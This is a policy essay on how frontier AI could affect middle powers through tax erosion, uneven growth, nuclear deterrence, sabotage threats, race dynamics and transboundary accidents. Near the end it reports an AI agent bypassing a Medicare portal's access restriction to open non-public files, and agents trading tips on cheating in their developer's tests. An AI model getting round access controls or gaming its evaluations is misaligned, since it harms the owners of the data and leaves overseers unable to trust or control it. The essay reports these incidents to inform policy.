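A hypothetical country has a national income of 100, of which 55 is wages. Foreign AI replaces a fifth of the wage work, worth 11, at half the cost. Employers save 11 in wages and pay 5.5 to the AI company abroad, so their profits rise by 5.5. The government taxes wages at 40 per cent and profits at 25 per cent, so it loses 4.4 in wage tax and recovers about 1.4 from the extra profit. If the displaced workers stay unemployed, production is unchanged but national income falls to 94.5, because 5.5 now goes to the AI company abroad.

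The government's net loss is 3.0. If the rest of the national income is profit taxed at 25 per cent, the government originally collected 33.25, so its revenue falls by about 9 per cent while national income falls by 5.5 per cent.

The result is quite different if the workers find other jobs, because their new output is then added to the AI's. The table assumes that each new job adds output equal to its wage.

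| Price of AI and fate of the workers | Paid abroad | National income | Change in tax |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half the old wages; workers stay unemployed | 5.5 | 94.5 | −3.0 |
| Half the old wages; new jobs at 60% of old pay | 5.5 | 101.1 | −0.4 |
| Half the old wages; new jobs at full old pay | 5.5 | 105.5 | +1.4 |
| A tenth of the old wages; workers stay unemployed | 1.1 | 98.9 | −1.9 |
| Almost the old wages; workers stay unemployed | 11.0 | 89.0 | −4.4 |

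If everyone finds a new job, national income rises once the new jobs pay more than half of the old wages, but tax revenue recovers only when they pay about 69 per cent. The last two rows show the effect of competition among AI suppliers. A monopolist charging almost as much as the workers were paid would take 11 out of the country, while competing suppliers might take 1.1. Tax revenue still falls with competing suppliers, because the government taxes profits less than wages.

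In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulate an average OECD country under six sets of assumptions. Total tax revenue over ten years is roughly flat in the best case and up to 15 per cent lower in the worst. Adding modest support for displaced workers raises the loss to the public finances to as much as 28 per cent. They also point out that if companies pass their savings on as lower prices, or AI developers offer services free, people are better off but there is no extra profit to tax. They don't present these results as predictions, and countries with different tax systems could do much better or worse.

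In the United States, growth might make up for the tax revenue lost as labour's share of income falls. ITIF (2026), a think tank, calculates that revenue would drop below the previous year's level only if labour's share fell from 57 to about 52 per cent in a single year. Even then, it calculates, growth would restore the revenue a year later unless the share kept falling. Labour's share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 per cent a year over the past 73 years. A middle power can't be so confident, because some of the income from its growth would belong to foreign companies and, as Leicht points out, it is the American tax base that grows with AI revenues.

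Countries that mainly tax spending are better protected than those that mainly tax labour. About three-quarters of American federal revenue comes from labour, according to Brookings, while many other advanced countries rely more on value-added tax. VAT applies to what people buy in the country, even if the profits go abroad, though unemployed workers will buy less. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) assesses newer ideas, including taxes on computing power and on tokens. A tax on computing power would raise little in a country with few data centres. A tax on the tokens its residents use could cover AI running abroad, but would make AI more expensive for the country's own companies.

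### How the gains differ between countries

Models of the world economy generally find that AI makes every group of countries richer, by unequal amounts. *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), considers how much of a country's work AI can affect, how ready its institutions and workforce are, and whether the country can get the technology. In the paper's more optimistic scenario, AI raises world output by nearly 4 per cent over a decade and American output by 5.6 per cent. In the less optimistic one, the figures are 1.3 and 1.9 per cent. China's gain is near the middle. The country is well prepared, but more of its economy is manufacturing, where AI has been less useful than in services.

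These differences are far too small to let one country outgrow the world. If the United States starts with 25 per cent of world output, its share rises to about 25.4 per cent in the optimistic scenario. But Cerutti and colleagues don't model unemployment, and they study a much less powerful technology than AGI.

Middle powers with poorer populations have more to fear. In advanced economies, up to 60 per cent of jobs are highly exposed to AI, against 42 per cent in emerging markets such as India and 26 per cent in low-income countries. Fewer exposed jobs means less disruption but also smaller gains. When Cerutti and colleagues assume limited access to AI, the effect on American growth is more than three times the effect in low-income countries. Better preparation narrows this gap but does not close it. Cerutti and colleagues also cite Alonso and others, who found that robots replacing unskilled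 workers could reduce GDP in developing countries. Poorer countries have been catching up with richer ones since 2000, and the Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* warns that AI could undermine this.

Rich countries also differ in how much they stand to gain from AI. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person in OECD and G20 economies. Over ten years, that would raise income per person by 1 per cent in the country that gains least and almost 10 per cent in the country that gains most. Earlier OECD research, reported by The Financial Express, found that AI could raise productivity as much in Britain as in the United States, but only half as much in Italy and Japan, which have been slower to adopt AI and have smaller sectors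 that could benefit from it.

### The case for adopting AI quickly

A country that hardly uses AI still gains something from trade, because it can buy cheaper goods and services from countries that do. But Filippucci and colleagues find that the benefit is moderate, since the country's exporters lose ground to competitors using AI. In the tax example, the companies that adopted AI cut their costs by 5.5 for every 100 of income. If they can therefore charge about 5 per cent less than companies in a neighbouring country that refused AI, that country's income will soon fall below 100.

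This is partly why Leicht and Ball want middle powers to concentrate on adoption. In their view, countries such as Britain and Japan were never going to win the race to build frontier AI, so they are free to focus on using it. These countries have an advantage over the poorest ones because they already have working industries and bureaucracies to transform. The faster economies grow, the further a delay leaves a country behind. A country that follows the leader's path five years late has 91 per cent of the leader's income if both grow at 2 per cent a year, but only half if they grow at 15 per cent.

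Domestic adoption of AI also gives foreign developers a reason to enter a country's market. Leicht argues that if a country has no strong, profitable industry that uses AI, frontier companies may not find it worthwhile to offer their full range of products there, especially if they have to adapt those products to local rules. A large consumer market might also attract them, but he thinks it is a less dependable draw.

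Adopting AI is not guaranteed to bring economic gains. After 2009 the United States spent $27 billion moving hospitals to digital records. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that more than a decade later, doctors spend about half their day filling them in. Adoption could also speed up the drain it is supposed to prevent, because every worker replaced by foreign AI adds a payment abroad. Leicht and Ball accept that income will shift from workers to owners of capital, and from the countries that use AI to those that build it. They leave open how middle powers should support their citizens when this happens, and which bottlenecks in the world economy these countries could occupy to earn some of the money back.

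In a June 2026 interview with the podcast host Tom Reed, Leicht suggested that countries begin by asking what will stay scarce once intelligence is abundant. Factories, skilled technicians and specialised industrial knowledge are plausible answers for Germany or Japan. But if a country earned a lot from them, the United States would have a reason to rebuild its own industry and stop relying on that country.

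## Whether nuclear and conventional forces would still deter the leader

A country with nuclear weapons can be very hard to invade even if its economy has fallen far behind. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet no stronger state has tried to overthrow its government by force since it built the bomb. James Fearon gives this example in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), where he argues that AGI is unlikely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so it can protect itself without matching the enemy's army or economy.

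Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability of nuclear forces to survive an attack and retaliate. If an enemy could destroy all of a state's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, those weapons would deter very little. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) defines mutual assured destruction as a situation in which both sides have second-strike capability and both know it.

### The British and French forces

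Britain and France both rely mainly on submarines. Each has four that carry ballistic missiles and keeps at least one at sea at all times. The French missiles have a range of about 10,000 kilometres, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *La dissuasion nucléaire française*. France also has Rafale aircraft that can carry a nuclear missile.

From 2008 France kept fewer than 300 warheads, and Space War recently put the total at around 290. On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that he had ordered an increase, the first since 1992 according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*. France will no longer publish its warhead total. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces attributes the increase to more complicated threats and expected improvements in other countries' defences.

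Britain has about 225 warheads by most estimates, with an official ceiling of 260. It makes its own warheads, but its Trident missiles come from a pool shared with the US Navy, which services them in Georgia. The prime minister can order a launch without American permission. But the Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, judged in 2014 that the force would probably last months rather than years if the United States ended all cooperation. So if the United States became the leading state, Britain would depend for its deterrent on the country it might need to deter. France makes its own missiles, warheads and submarines, so it does not have this problem.

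India's missiles can reach China but not the American mainland, so they could deter only one of the two likely leaders.

### How AI might find or stop the weapons

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that second-strike forces were becoming easier to destroy even without advanced AI. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. States protect their weapons by putting them in hardened shelters or hiding them. More accurate missiles make the shelters less useful, and better sensors and faster data processing make hiding harder. AI could greatly speed up the analysis of sensor data, and a small arsenal gives the attacker fewer weapons to find.

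Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are more sceptical. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they concluded that even with AI, it would still be very difficult for an attacker to destroy all of an enemy's weapons at once, shoot down its missiles, or disable the command system that gives the order to fire. This is mainly because the attacker needs almost complete success and the defender can respond.

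Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and the newest ones are extremely quiet. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. AI might combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that look for wakes. Underwater drones could carry more sensors. But the ocean is vast, most drones have limited endurance, and a defender can play recordings of submarines to create false targets. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 more years.

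These arguments are less reassuring for Britain and France than for the United States. On an ordinary day, an attacker might need to find only one submarine, because the others would be in port, where they are easy targets. The attacker would also know where each patrol begins, and could try to follow a submarine as it left its base. The US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. France can send more submarines to sea at short notice, but only if it has some warning.

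Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which they can move between hiding places. AI is well suited to searching satellite images for these launchers, and an attacker who could narrow the search area would need fewer warheads to destroy them. The defender can respond cheaply by putting netting over roads, building dummy launchers, or driving the real ones faster. Britain and France have no such launchers and could build some in case they lose their submarines, though they have much less empty land in which to hide them.

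Missile defence faces different physical limits. An American system would have less than 30 minutes to detect missiles fired from Russia or China, track them as they travel at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but the AI would need good data on the decoys, which the enemy would hide or falsify. Decoys are also usually cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy puts the cost of one proposed American system at about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and even that system might stop only North Korea's long-range missiles, not Russia's. These limits should reassure Russia more than Britain, since a single British submarine carries few missiles by Russian standards.

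Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon mentions underwater drones and small devices smuggled into the enemy's territory. A middle power would have to develop these before it needed them, and a democracy might find it politically impossible to hide bombs in an allied country.

AI may help more with hacking than with any of these physical tasks. A cyberattack could disable early-warning systems or block the order to retaliate, but the attacker can't test its software on the real network without risking discovery and a nuclear response. Fearon recommends isolating command systems from outside networks much more strictly. Each British missile submarine also carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate, so cutting communications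 with London would not reliably prevent a launch.

Most of these countermeasures take time. If AI progressed from human-level to far beyond it in a few months, a leader might find weapons faster than their owners could hide them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani take this possibility seriously, but think military organisations would still need time to test and adopt the technology. They also point out that other states might not notice a sudden improvement in the analysis of existing intelligence, as they would a new network of ocean sensors. Britain and France replace their submarines only every few decades, so they would have to rely on quicker changes such as new decoys and patrol patterns.

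### A one-in-ten chance of retaliation

Suppose a submarine carries 40 warheads, the maximum Britain set for each of its boats in 2010. An attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the submarine before it fires, and a 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead if it does fire. The average number of warheads that arrive is 40 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.4, which seems like a nearly complete success for the attacker.

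But the average is misleading. The submarine has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, and if it does, an average of four of its 40 warheads will arrive. The chance that all 40 fail is then 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent, so the overall chance that at least one arrives is 0.1 × 0.985, or about 10 per cent.

| Assumptions | Average number arriving | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---:|---:|
| One submarine; each warhead stopped with 90% probability | 0.4 | 9.9% |
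| One submarine; each warhead stopped with 99% probability | 0.04 | 3.3% |
| One submarine; 90% chance that the defence stops everything, otherwise nothing | 0.4 | 1.0% |
| Two submarines, found independently; each warhead stopped with 90% probability | 0.8 | 18.7% |

The third row shows how much depends on whether the warheads succeed or fail independently. A defence that can handle decoys might stop every warhead, while one that cannot might stop hardly any. The last row may also be too optimistic, because a method that finds one submarine would probably find the second.

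A 10 per cent chance of losing a city should deter a government that only wants more territory or influence. It might not deter one that expects an imminent nuclear attack anyway. Nuclear strategists disagree about the value of a first strike that leaves some enemy warheads intact. Many academics think that even a few survivors make the strike pointless, whereas US policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. A small nuclear power is worse off if the leader takes the American view, because its whole arsenal may be no larger than the part of Russia's that would survive an attack.

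The attacker would not know the probabilities either. It could not rehearse destroying another country's submarines, so its estimate of 90 per cent would come from simulations. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI could make military deception more effective and so help deterrence survive. However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that nuclear powers afraid of losing their weapons may put them on hair-trigger alert. A country could therefore keep its deterrent and still face a greater risk of accidental war.

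### What a nuclear threat cannot protect

Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. Britain or France would care more about surviving as an independent country than the United States or China would care about occupying it, so its threat to retaliate against an invasion would be easy to believe.

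The same reasoning makes the threat useless in most economic disputes. If the leading state raised the price of its AI or cut off access, as Washington did for 18 days in June 2026, nobody would expect Paris to risk nuclear war over it. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces maintains that the nuclear force protects France from blackmail, which is plausible when someone threatens to bomb French cities. But economic dominance could come about through thousands of contracts, none of them worth a war on its own.

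Winter-Levy points out that economic sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns have a very poor record against nuclear-armed states. The United States and South Korea have a combined economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but they have had little success in changing what its government does. However, North Korea's rulers have been willing to keep their people poor and isolated, and British and French voters might replace a government that tried to resist in the same way.

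A nuclear power could instead threaten to attack if the leader went on developing superintelligence. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori et al., 2025) argues that such a red line would be "both hazy and terminal". It would be hazy because AI research has no obvious point where it becomes intolerable. A larger training run or another automated laboratory might look much like the last one. It would be terminal because the threatened response is nuclear war, with no smaller steps before it. A French president would have to choose near-certain destruction now over possible domination later, and the leader would reasonably doubt that anyone would.

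### Conventional forces

Most middle powers have only conventional forces. AI could make those forces more useful for defence, because better targeting makes movement more dangerous, and attackers have to cross open ground while defenders can stay hidden. Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders for this reason if both sides had it. Cyberattacks might also discourage an invasion by making each side unsure whether its own weapons would work.

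Much of this advantage disappears if only one side has the best AI. The leader might repair the flaws in its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications and sensors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage that lets a state subdue others without overcoming their nuclear deterrents. Its examples include advanced drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. Japan or Canada would be much more exposed to this than France. Many allies also fly American fighters that need American spare parts and software updates.

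A leader would still need time to turn better AI into military strength. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would have to apply it to specific tasks at a reasonable cost, and some of those applications might fail. Production and training could take long enough to give a middle power with good intelligence and a capable arms industry a few years to adapt, but only if the leader's factories grew more slowly than its AI improved.

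### Threatening to sabotage the leader's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can prevent a decisive advantage by threatening to sabotage any project that might produce one. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

A state would begin with espionage. It could then secretly tamper with a rival's training data or bribe an employee to alter a model. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling systems, and later fire missiles at the building. Beyond that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Because a state can start small and increase the pressure, its threat is easier to believe than a nuclear red line.

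According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the developer could do little to protect itself. Nobody can currently defend data centres above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal employees could still get in. They therefore believe mutual sabotage is already the default relationship between the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they want states to agree on how each kind of attack would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. AI systems might eventually do the inspections and report violations without revealing trade secrets.

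The proposal's biggest weakness is that its red lines would remain almost as vague, even though crossing one would be less final. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but states might disagree about whether a data centre was serving customers or automating dangerous research. Inspections would help resolve such disagreements, but a state close to a decisive advantage would have the most reason to refuse them. Rendall and colleagues cite a reply by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the changes the proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

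IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that China would probably notice if American AI took off over months or years. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could leave China too little time to respond. Sabotage may only delay a country whose computing power is spread across many sites. Karl Mueller argues in his contribution to Kreps and colleagues that covert attacks are easy to deny, which weakens deterrence against the saboteur.

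It is also unclear how much states have to fear. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, they have less reason to risk a war to stop a rival from building it. But *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) predicts that China and Russia would see an American superintelligence project as an existential threat because it could make their nuclear forces vulnerable. That fear could lead to an attack even if it were mistaken. CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

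In principle, a middle power could help sabotage the leader's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a project could be disabled if "any rival" considered it an unacceptable risk, and they think most AI companies are easy to spy on. British and French intelligence agencies could probably carry out at least some covert sabotage, but the likely retaliation would stop them. The leader could withdraw access to its AI and its intelligence, and could also stop servicing Britain's Trident missiles. Japan and Canada would face similar losses, and they have no nuclear deterrent of their own.

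A middle power would be much safer helping one superpower sabotage the other, but that could bring its partner closer to the decisive advantage MAIM is supposed to prevent. It might do better by supplying inspectors both sides trust, or by withholding equipment. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* concedes that the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could delay an AI programme through the chip supply chain, though it expects the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years.

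### Allies without nuclear weapons

Japan, South Korea, Germany and Canada rely on an American promise to defend them, if necessary with nuclear weapons. The promise has always raised the question of whether an American president would risk New York to save Tokyo or Berlin, and AI could change the answer. If AI gave the United States better missile defences and helped it find more Chinese weapons, the United States would risk less by defending Japan, and China would have more reason to believe the promise. If China gained those advantages instead, the promise would become harder to believe. CNAS (2025) recommended that Washington consult its allies closely about these effects.

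An American lead would strengthen the US security guarantee to its allies against China, but the guarantee does not protect them from the United States itself. Washington could ask for more in return because its allies would have no equally powerful protector to turn to. A hint that it might withdraw its protection could be enough to make them comply, without any threat of force.

France has begun to offer some European states a partial alternative. Under Macron's policy of "forward deterrence", Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden could take part in French nuclear exercises and temporarily host French nuclear-capable aircraft, according to OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026). The policy builds on an older idea. France has accepted since 1972 that events outside its territory can affect its vital interests, according to Fayet's *La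 dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* (2026).

But the French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons, based on France's own interests. French policy could also change after the 2027 presidential election. Egmont Institute's *Dissuasion avancée* stresses that Macron presented the plan as a complement to NATO's deterrence, not a replacement. The plan would make it harder for an attacker to assume that a war in Poland would not involve French nuclear weapons, but it would not reduce Poland's dependence on American AI.

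Asian allies and Canada have no similar offer. Some could build their own bombs, and Fearon thinks AGI might make nuclear weapons easier to acquire. But the work would probably take years and would break their commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A leader that detected the programme could cut off trade and technology or attack the facilities before the first weapon was ready. North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul to discourage such an attack while it built its bombs. Japan and Canada have no comparable way to threaten the United States or China.

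## Exposure to disasters caused by another country's AI

Deterrence works against governments that choose to do harm, but it can't prevent an accident. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium onto British hills, and some farmers there faced restrictions on selling sheep until 2012. Britain had no say in how the Soviet Union ran its reactors, and middle powers have about as little say in how American and Chinese companies build frontier AI.

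The worst accident would be a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Copies of such a system could run on suitable computers anywhere. Misuse would also cross borders. A developer in California decides which questions about viruses its model refuses to answer, but a bad decision could lead to an epidemic that starts in Delhi. The leading states might also go to war over AI, and allies that host American bases or data centres would be obvious targets.

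### Why the leader might accept a risk that others would refuse

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the decision that causes it. Suppose a leading state is considering a more powerful AI system. The system has a 90 per cent chance of working, which would be worth 100 to the leader and 10 to a middle power that gets some cheaper medicines and software. It has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which each would lose 500. The leader's expected result is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or +40, so it goes ahead. The middle power's is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 500, or −41, so it would refuse if it had a say.

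With these stakes, the leader would accept any risk of disaster below about 17 per cent, while the middle power would accept only about 2 per cent. The leader would accept more risk even if it were neither reckless nor hostile, because it counts its own possible losses in full and leaves out everyone else's.

Refusing to use the new system would not protect the middle power, which would give up its gain of 10 and still face the disaster. To win the middle power's consent, the leader would have to raise that gain to about 56, the point at which the middle power breaks even. This would leave the leader with 54, slightly too little to justify its own risk. If ten middle powers are in the same position, the expected loss to them and the leader combined is 370.

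If the leader stood to lose more than 900 in the disaster, it would refuse the gamble too. States therefore disagree most about disasters the leader expects to survive, and about small risks of worse disasters.

### What a race does to the risk

Competition gives the leader another reason to accept risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

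The winning team gets 1 if it succeeds, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. When the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a losing team gets 0, so a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable it or any other team is, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en. A higher µ means ability matters more and corner-cutting matters less. The table gives the risk when µ is 1.

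| Teams and enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |

The percentages are not forecasts, but they suggest that a middle power that builds frontier AI to reduce its exposure would usually raise the risk instead, by adding a team to the race. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Extra teams can then lower the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to cut corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging projects and building trust between rivals, and a middle power could help with both.

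In their model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, drops that restriction. Each of two states can either race to superintelligence, with a 15 per cent chance that the winner loses control of it, or pause to make it safe, which removes the risk but takes time. A safe win is worth 1, and a loss of control lowers both states' payoffs by C.

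Suppose two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest, and there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. According to the preprint's formulas, each will pause if the other does, provided C is at least about 1.6. If the other is racing, pausing makes sense only once C reaches about 8.9. Between those values, both states would be better off pausing together, but each has to trust the other to pause. A treaty to halt superintelligence would be one way to provide that trust.

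The preprint leaves out bystanders, but adding one is easy. A bystander that gains nothing from either state's victory would want a pause however small C was. If C were 1, the two states would race, and the bystander would face a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe.

The preprint argues that governments and the public increasingly see losing control of AI as seriously harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. Its evidence includes open letters from researchers, opinion polls, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. This is fairly weak evidence about what the leading states will do. The preprint also cites President Biden's order that developers share safety test results with the government, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The 15 per cent is also an assumption, loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely.

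### Whether a wide lead would make the leader careful

A decisive lead might make everyone safer if close races are dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster falls from 75 per cent with a lead of 0.25 to 25 per cent with a lead of 0.75, and to zero with a lead of 1. A middle power worried mainly about accidents might therefore prefer one state to be far ahead, even though that state could then dominate it.

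The follower may keep racing even if the leader pauses. Suppose the leader in the moratorium model has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states behave alike. Once C exceeds about 1.4, the leader will pause even if the follower races. But the follower will keep racing until C reaches about 3.6, because the leader's pause raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. When only the follower races, the overall risk of catastrophe is 38 per cent of 15 per cent, or a little under 6 per cent. That is much lower than the 15 per cent risk when both race, but still three times what the middle power in the first example would accept.

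Both models also assume that a state willing to go slowly can make its AI completely safe. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a two-year lead gives the leader time to look for a method but does not guarantee that it will find one, and the leader might spend that time on weapons or economic growth instead. It might also accept more risk than others want. The leader in the first example had no rival but still accepted a 10 per cent chance of disaster because it stood to gain ten times as much as the middle power.

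### The breach of an Australian government portal

In June 2026 an American company's AI caused a minor accident in Australia. An internal OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching public spending on medicine as part of a test. A statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. The agent bypassed the restriction and opened non-public files containing aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

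Documents tabled in parliament show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to draw up a timeline:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email |
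| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI attributed the four weeks between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, during that time. The government formally heard of the breach a week after the meeting. Australia was responsible for the last nine days of delay.

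Altman declined to appear before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). OpenAI had by then warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about misbehaving agents. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged that notification was currently at their own discretion and said they would welcome a law requiring it (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

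On 10 November Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review, but did not publish the review. He promised a regulator that can penalise AI companies, and plans to bring a bill to parliament in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) described a possible "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Albanese presented mandatory incident reporting as settled, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) was only that the government "consider" it.

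It is unclear whether OpenAI broke existing law. Australia prohibits computer intrusion, but such offences generally depend on what a person knew and intended, and OpenAI says the breach was an accident. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents spent about two months on a little-used programming wiki, where they made more than 15,000 edits and traded tips on how to cheat in the company's tests. OpenAI confirmed the incident publicly only after Reuters reported it, and no American law required it to do so. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI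 but would not say when.

These incidents did little damage and are a poor guide to how likely a catastrophe is. They are better evidence that an affected government may depend on a foreign company to find the problem and warn the right people.

### Cyber defence without the best models

States without frontier models are also more exposed to deliberate attacks. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected vulnerability and now take about ten hours. A defender with the best AI can find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers exploit them. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that most governments and central banks had no access to the strongest cyber models and could come to depend on American firms for their security. Partner countries that had access lost it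 during the American restrictions of June 2026.

Unequal defences make the externality worse. If better protection reduced the leader's loss in the earlier example from 500 to 100, the leader would accept any risk below 50 per cent, while an unprotected middle power would still want to stop at 2 per cent. A cyberattack can also spread far beyond its target. In 2017 a worm released by hackers disrupted hospitals across England and infected more than 200,000 computers worldwide before a researcher found a way to stop it.

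The Australian government has told its agencies that they do not need the most advanced models to stay protected and should repair known flaws and replace old systems, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. That is good advice for the Medicare portal, an outdated system whose breach Kwon called "not super-sophisticated", but it helps less with flaws that nobody has reported yet. In October several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs after foreign researchers used AI to find vulnerabilities in a popular programming language. Agencies could act quickly because the researchers had told them about the vulnerabilities.

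Chatham House wants middle powers to share information about threats, create cross-border response teams, and set up emergency channels in countries such as Switzerland and Singapore. These measures would spread a warning quickly once one middle power had it, but they would still need someone with access to the best models to provide the warning.

### What international law offers

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests in the American state of Washington. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible and ordered it to pay compensation. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. By analogy, the United States could be held responsible for failing to control an American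 AI company, even though the company is private.

The UN's International Law Commission developed the idea in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. Under the articles, a state should assess a hazardous activity before authorising it, notify the countries it might harm, and consult them about precautions. The articles expressly include activities with a low probability of disastrous harm. A binding treaty requires prompt notice of any nuclear accident likely to spread harmful radiation abroad, but AI has no equivalent. States adopted the treaty within five months of the Chernobyl accident, which the Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge until two days later, after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout.

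The 2001 articles never became a treaty, although courts treat some of the duties in them as binding custom. They cover only harm caused through "physical consequences", which fits an epidemic much better than someone opening files on a server. They also require a state only to take appropriate care, not to prevent all harm, and governments have not agreed what appropriate care means for frontier AI. A victim would also have to prove the link between a model and the harm. If terrorists used several models and a textbook to make a virus, it could be impossible to show that one American model had made the difference.

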